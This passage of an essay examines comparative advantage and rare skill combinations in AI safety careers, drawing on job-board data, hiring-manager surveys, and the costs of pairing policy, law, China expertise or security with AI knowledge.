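Todd's other question for hiring managers is what the rejected candidates would do instead, which can reverse the hiring decision. Suppose Dia could do work worth 3 elsewhere, while Ben has nothing useful to go to. Putting Dia in the bridging role still gives 21, but giving Ana that role while Dia works elsewhere gives 23. A hiring manager may know how Dia interviewed, but is much less likely to know how good her other offer is.

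Surveys can help someone compare their skills with those of people they haven't met. 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations each year about the skills they most needed, but in 2018 it had no matching survey of the community's skills, so readers could learn that a skill was in demand but not whether many others were about to supply it. Todd offered only an impression that software engineering, mathematics and philosophy were relatively common and the arts and humanities relatively uncommon.

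Todd called the article research notes and said 80,000 Hours was "pretty uncertain" about many of the findings and even about how best to define the terms. 80,000 Hours still listed the article among its personal fit highlights in 2026.

In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, West (2022) writes that the theory, in West's experience, "leads people astray more frequently than it is helpful", because applicants seldom know who else is available. West thinks they should apply and let the hiring manager decide. Some potential recruits to the Centre for Effective Altruism told West that they were the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database. They reasoned that this was their comparative advantage, so they should stay and leave the Centre's jobs to others. West's reply was that they had considered what they could supply but not what was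 needed. The world may need a mediocre graphic designer at the right organisation more than a superb database optimiser somewhere else.

The database optimisers had confused comparative advantage with absolute advantage, so West's example counts against telling people to work out their comparative advantage alone, but not against the theory. People with a rare combination of skills can easily make the same mistake. Someone who notices that nobody else has both their skills has considered only the supply of that combination, not the demand for it.

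Applying for things at least tests demand. Jay Bailey, a software engineer who commented on West's post, had had little luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism but kept winning small prizes in its writing contests. He wondered whether he should combine the two skills and explain AI safety research to others, and West agreed that the prizes were meaningful evidence. Applying is a weaker test where no job exists yet. An organisation that has never employed anyone who knows both ML and law may not realise it could use such a person, and it won't advertise for one.

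### One person or two

The bridging role in Ana's field was for one person. Real employers can often hire two specialists, or ask the ones they have to talk to each other, so nobody needs both skills.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay explained the difference between comparative advantage and being on the Pareto frontier with two programmers, one of whom also writes well. If they can divide a project that needs programming and writing, the good writer should write and the other should program. This is ordinary comparative advantage, and being on the Pareto frontier hardly matters. It does matter if the project is a book that teaches programming, because the same person has to do both. The best author may be someone who programs less well than one colleague and writes less well than another.

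As a rough illustration, suppose that in the invented field, before Dia arrives, Ben takes the bridging role, Ana does ML, and Cai spends a tenth of the working week answering Ben's legal questions. If they understand each other perfectly, Ben's bridging work is worth 6, because his ML skill now limits it. Cai's law work falls to 7.2, so the total is 8 + 7.2 + 6 = 21.2, compared with 20 when Ana takes the bridging role. If misunderstandings destroy a fifth of the value of Ben's work, the total falls back to 20. The case for one person with both skills therefore depends largely on how badly specialists misunderstand each other.

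One software engineer liked Wentworth's idea at first but came to see it as a curse, because so much useful work goes undone when too few people have the right pair of fairly basic skills. Good written instructions for home repairs are scarce, for example, because they need someone who can both repair a house and write clearly. The engineer first suggested teamwork, as when a technical founder and a business founder start a company together. But people from different fields sometimes misunderstand each other badly. Business people routinely misjudge what is easy for software to do, and developers misjudge what customers will pay for. Each would have to know something about the other's field to see the opportunity at all.

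The academic who had trained in two distant fields and found no problems at their intersection made a similar point about research. The further apart two fields are, the harder it is for their specialists to communicate. A chemist and a sociologist, for example, would each need a crash course in the other's subject before they could find out whether they had anything to work on together.

A gap isn't necessarily important. A consultant who combined probability theory, algorithms and business data didn't think it would be a big deal if nobody had that combination. A few large companies would have slightly less efficient algorithms, which might cost them millions of dollars over the years.

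Two specialists are usually enough when they can agree in advance on what each will hand over. For example, a lawyer can check a finished contract for an engineering team without learning to program. One person with both skills has an advantage when each decision depends on both subjects, or when the hard part is noticing the problem. A middle option, which the software engineer also recommended, is to be expert in one subject and learn a little of the other. A brilliant architect with only a little skill at teaching may be among the best people available to teach architecture. Similarly, a lawyer might learn enough ML to recognise when a question is technical and to understand the answer, without becoming good enough to do the research. That takes much less time than a second career, but it only works if an ML researcher is willing to answer the lawyer's questions.

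## The combinations recommended in AI safety and what they cost

Most of the jobs that advisers recommend to people with rare skill combinations call for someone like that lawyer, with one deep skill and a working knowledge of another. The combinations differ in which skill must be deep, how hard the other is to acquire, and how good the evidence is that employers want both.

The most detailed hiring figures come from Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026). Zurek counted the skill tags on AI safety and security jobs listed on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The average job had about 1.6 tags and some had three, so probably between a third and two thirds of the jobs needed more than one skill.

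| Pair of tags | Jobs | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and policy | 414 | 11.3% |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 9.9% |
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 6.3% |
| Research and information security | 192 | 5.3% |
| Operations and management | 153 | 4.2% |
| Legal and policy | 27 | 0.7% |

Zurek concluded that there is strong demand for people who combine skills, "often from very different domains". The most common pairs, though, seem to come from similar domains. Many researchers can program, and many security specialists started out as software engineers. Management and operations is perhaps the pair with the best evidence behind it. Of 349 leadership jobs, 21% needed both, while fewer than 9% needed research skill. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running AI safety organisations,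 who also found good chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire.

The tags record only the main skills for a job. A policy analyst job that also requires a rough understanding of how developers train a model probably has only the policy tag. Zurek's figures are therefore weak evidence about demand for a shallow second skill, which is what much of the advice is about. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, so the figures aren't fully independent of its advice.

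### Technical skill with policy

Technical governance is AI governance work that requires technical knowledge, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, controlling chip exports and setting security standards. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives an example of why this work matters. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a certain performance level. Within months, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed to put it just under the limit.

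Someone who understood both chips and rule-writing might have foreseen this while the rule was still a draft. Officials may have noticed the gap and accepted it. But two specialists working separately could miss it, because the engineer may not know what the limit is for and the lawyer may not know which numbers a manufacturer can easily change.

Technical knowledge need not be deep to be useful in policy. *Techies Wanted*, a post encouraging engineers to consider policy, repeats a story about an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning a model (training a finished model a little further) takes only a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. Learning this apparently persuaded the policymaker to support restricting the open release of some models. Any machine learning student could have explained it. 80,000 Hours says that people with a computer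 science bachelor's degree or a machine learning master's often find that people in Washington value their knowledge highly, though they may think these qualifications modest themselves. They should be able to follow a research paper and explain it to a senator's aide. Technical governance research is more demanding and requires many of the same skills as AI safety research.

80,000 Hours also says that there are far more open roles than people qualified to fill them, but gives no count. Employers' reports suggest that policy experience may be at least as scarce as technical skill. Barnes's respondents had trouble finding people with policy experience. John Teichman of MATS Research, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and heard that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works.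 They may not know, for instance, which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Few of the interviews were about governance, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Both shortages could exist if policy offices lack engineers and the engineers who apply lack policy experience.

Hiring managers interviewed in 2023 described a somewhat different gap. They wanted people who combined two policy skills, judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and working out exactly what an official or company would have to do to carry it out. They also wanted technical researchers who could handle vague questions, such as how good decentralised AI training will get. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) treats those interviews as the fullest public account of hiring in governance. It reports that newer but unpublished data point to a need for people who combine technical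 understanding with policy knowledge.

Engineers who move into policy mainly give up salary. AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments or think tanks do, and the gap widens with seniority. Policy jobs are also less secure and often involve more talking and writing than building. The experience is fairly quick to get, since Barnes's respondents thought one to three years was plenty.

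How much political skill an engineer needs depends on the job. *Techies Wanted* argues that most of these roles don't require an extensive political background or unusually good social skills, which is plausible for someone designing tests at a research organisation. For jobs inside government, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says political and relationship-building skills matter as much as expertise. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship. Many are partisan, and even a past donation can tie a person to one party.

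### Knowledge of China with AI policy

Demand for people who understand both China and AI policy may be growing. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026 led to new government talks on AI governance and safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. American officials will need to know whom to talk to, and that is hard to work out. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders gave its economic planning agency the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries, but never announced it. Someone relying on official announcements would miss this, and a China specialist with no interest in AI might never have looked for it.

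80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI. It reached that figure in 2021 by guessing that fewer than 1,000 people worked in AI governance and that under 10% of them worked on this. It based the second guess on two organisations where three of 60 staff worked on China, so one more hire would have raised that count by a third. 80,000 Hours has since added developments from 2025 and 2026 to the review but has not updated the estimate, which is therefore a poor guide to how crowded the field is now.

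Demand is uncertain too. 80,000 Hours is unsure how much room the main long-term research groups have for full-time China staff, and says translators may struggle to find full-time work specialising in AI safety. The best evidence of demand is Barnes's survey, in which Mandarin speakers were among the hardest people to find, but Barnes does not report how many organisations wanted them.

Jeffrey Ding started his ChinAI newsletter without waiting for a job opening, and he still writes it. He has noted that Western reporting on AI is quickly translated for Chinese readers, while English readers get much less of what the Chinese write. In *ChinAI #365*, he covers a Chinese article about automated web traffic and asks readers for voluntary payments. Anyone with good Mandarin could have started the newsletter, but choosing what to translate also takes some knowledge of AI.

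For most think tank work on the subject, 80,000 Hours suggests Mandarin and a background in international relations, China studies or security. Jobs in China need strong Chinese and familiarity with the culture. Even for people with all this, 80,000 Hours expects little impact in the median case. To have a large impact, a person has to be in the right place at the right time and have the judgement to push in the right direction. AI also has to have major effects, and coordination has to be possible but not something that would happen anyway. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path to some people, because the impact could be very large if all of this holds and because China expertise is useful elsewhere.

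Gaining expertise on China can also keep someone out of jobs that use it. A US security clearance gives access to secret information, and significant ties with China can prevent even an American citizen from getting one. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule a person out of some Western government jobs. Working for Huawei or another company under US trade restrictions could hurt a person's chances more.

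Time in China doesn't always hurt someone's chances of a US government job. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for years and later became deputy national security adviser, and a US government scholarship for future federal employees lists China among its preferred destinations. 80,000 Hours also expects only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it names to need a security clearance. But someone who wants to advise the US government on Chinese AI should ask people in the relevant offices before moving to Beijing, because two years there might improve their Chinese but make the job harder to get.

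### Law with machine learning

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that researches the legal problems AI raises, has advertised research posts that don't require this combination, though it looks like the natural employer for someone who has it. For research fellowships paying $100,000 to $154,000, with a deadline in January 2026, LawAI expected most promising candidates to have a law degree or another relevant graduate degree. It listed a computer science degree only as an example of an optional extra, and told applicants they could be highly competitive without any of the extras. LawAI's *Research Scholar 2026*, an advertisement for one-year posts, does not call for any technical skill.

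LawAI especially welcomes computer scientists, among others, to its *Winter Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*, which does not require legal experience. The institute therefore seems happy to take on lawyers who can't program and computer scientists who aren't lawyers, and it can get both skills by employing two people.

Some jobs need one person with both legal and technical skills. 80,000 Hours mentions that Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek advertise compliance roles with titles like "AGI Legal Counsel", which require legal expertise and some technical fluency. *What lawyers can do for AI safety* describes two young research fields, law-following AI (designing AI agents that obey the law) and legal alignment. A researcher designing such an agent has to decide what a statute requires and whether training can make the agent comply. These are plausible uses for the combination, but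 they don't show how many such people employers want to hire.

Zurek found only 44 jobs with a legal tag in three years, 27 of which also had the policy tag, and concluded that legal skills are not in very high demand and that the field probably doesn't need to recruit more lawyers. That goes a little too far, since many jobs are never posted on the board and a legal role at an AI company may not look like a safety job. Still, the evidence of demand for people who know both law and machine learning comes mostly from what advisers say and a few examples.

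A US law degree takes three years, and an engineer would give up their salary for that time. 80,000 Hours' *Should you go to law school in the US* put tuition and fees at nearly $70,000 a year at many highly ranked private schools in 2021, or about $210,000 before living costs, though some state universities charged residents less than $20,000 a year. Many first-year students report 50 to 60 hours of coursework a week. 80,000 Hours also describes law school as a "reset" button because what someone did beforehand usually has little effect on which legal jobs they can get, so an engineer's technical skill would count for little in most of those jobs.

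80,000 Hours recommends law school mainly to people with a clear plan for the degree. It warns that many students who intend to go into policy end up practising law, sometimes because of their loans. A policy master's takes two years. Someone who only wants to research legal questions can learn enough without a law degree, though they generally can't give professional legal advice.

### Security with governance

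Some proposed AI rules depend on security. If two countries agree to limit how they train powerful models, each has to check how the other uses its chips, and the checks have to withstand a government trying to cheat. Someone drafting such an agreement needs to know which checks would work and which of those governments would accept.

Chaver says in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that policy research organisations such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) need people with a strong security background, policy skills and an understanding of catastrophic risks. RAND's report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, became a voluntary industry standard. IAPS promoted verifying where chips are, which Nvidia later developed as a feature. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure,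 equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time.

80,000 Hours' *AI security* agrees with Chaver that people who can translate between the technology and the law are rare and valuable. But Chaver works for Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' main funder, and 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver in its review, so the two opinions are not independent. Neither cites vacancies that went unfilled because no candidate had both skills.

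The evidence of demand for security on its own is much better. Zurek found that 314 of 645 jobs at AI companies, nearly half, required it. Zurek's list of eight common pairs does not include information security and policy. A good security engineer may therefore face the same problem as Ana does when Ben is weak at machine learning. The engineer may be the only person available who also understands policy, but still do more good in an ordinary security job.

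Security has to be the deep skill in this combination. 80,000 Hours thinks most people can pick up the necessary AI knowledge much more easily than they can learn security, which takes practice at thinking like an attacker. It advises experienced security professionals to start applying for jobs right away. They may not take much of a pay cut, since even nonprofits can match ordinary security salaries, though governments pay less.

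### How long it takes and how long there may be

Knowledge of AI is the faster part to learn in most of these combinations. Several of Barnes's respondents said that, except for technical research jobs, a short course or a fellowship can teach enough about AI to someone with talent or one to three years of relevant experience. One AI governance course that 80,000 Hours recommends takes six days full-time. Law, fluent Mandarin and serious security skill all take years to learn. A lawyer, a Mandarin speaker or a security engineer can therefore acquire a rare combination in months, while a student who starts with neither part may need most of a decade.

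Suppose someone's work is worth 1 unit a year now and would be worth 1.5 after a three-year law degree, during which they produce nothing. Ignoring tuition, the degree increases the total value of their work only if that work keeps mattering for more than nine years after they enrol. A full-time three-month course that raised the value to 1.2 would increase the total after a year and a half. The numbers are invented, but a long qualification is worthwhile only if there are enough years left in which to use it.

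Forecasters disagree about whether that future exists. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who starts law school in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2030, so if this forecast is right, law school would make little sense as preparation for work on AI safety.

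Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. If they are right, legislatures and courts could still be working out how to govern AI well into the 2030s, and a nine-year plan is not absurd. A person unsure which forecast to believe has good reason to prefer the short course, or to use a slow-to-learn skill they already have.

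### What AI tools can supply

A lawyer who needs only a little machine learning can now ask an AI model instead of studying the subject. A model can explain a training method to a lawyer, or an export rule to an engineer, in a few minutes, and can answer follow-up questions that used to require a colleague. This probably makes a shallow second skill less scarce, and so less of an advantage.

People can get an answer from an AI model without being able to judge it. Teichman's interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because senior engineers notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Likewise, an engineer who asks a model about administrative law may not notice if the answer overlooks the question a court would care about most. This extrapolates from programming, and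 better models will make fewer such mistakes. But the interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and judgement and skill with people to become more important.

Employers also want things other than knowledge that an AI model can't give its user, such as citizenship, a security clearance, a licence to practise law or a politician's trust. 80,000 Hours says that politicians rely heavily on people they trust because they have no time to become experts themselves. Someone breaking into a new part of Washington might have 20 or 30 introductory coffees. Much of what Teichman's interviewees wanted from governance candidates, such as a sense of political timing, also comes from working in government rather than reading about it.

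Deep skills aren't safe from AI either. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed releasing its model Mythos after it found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. In their first month with it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in the whole previous year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that new programmes to train security specialists could be valuable, depending on how models like Mythos change the work. A security engineer with ten years' experience can use such a model now, but a beginner has to guess which parts of the job will be left.
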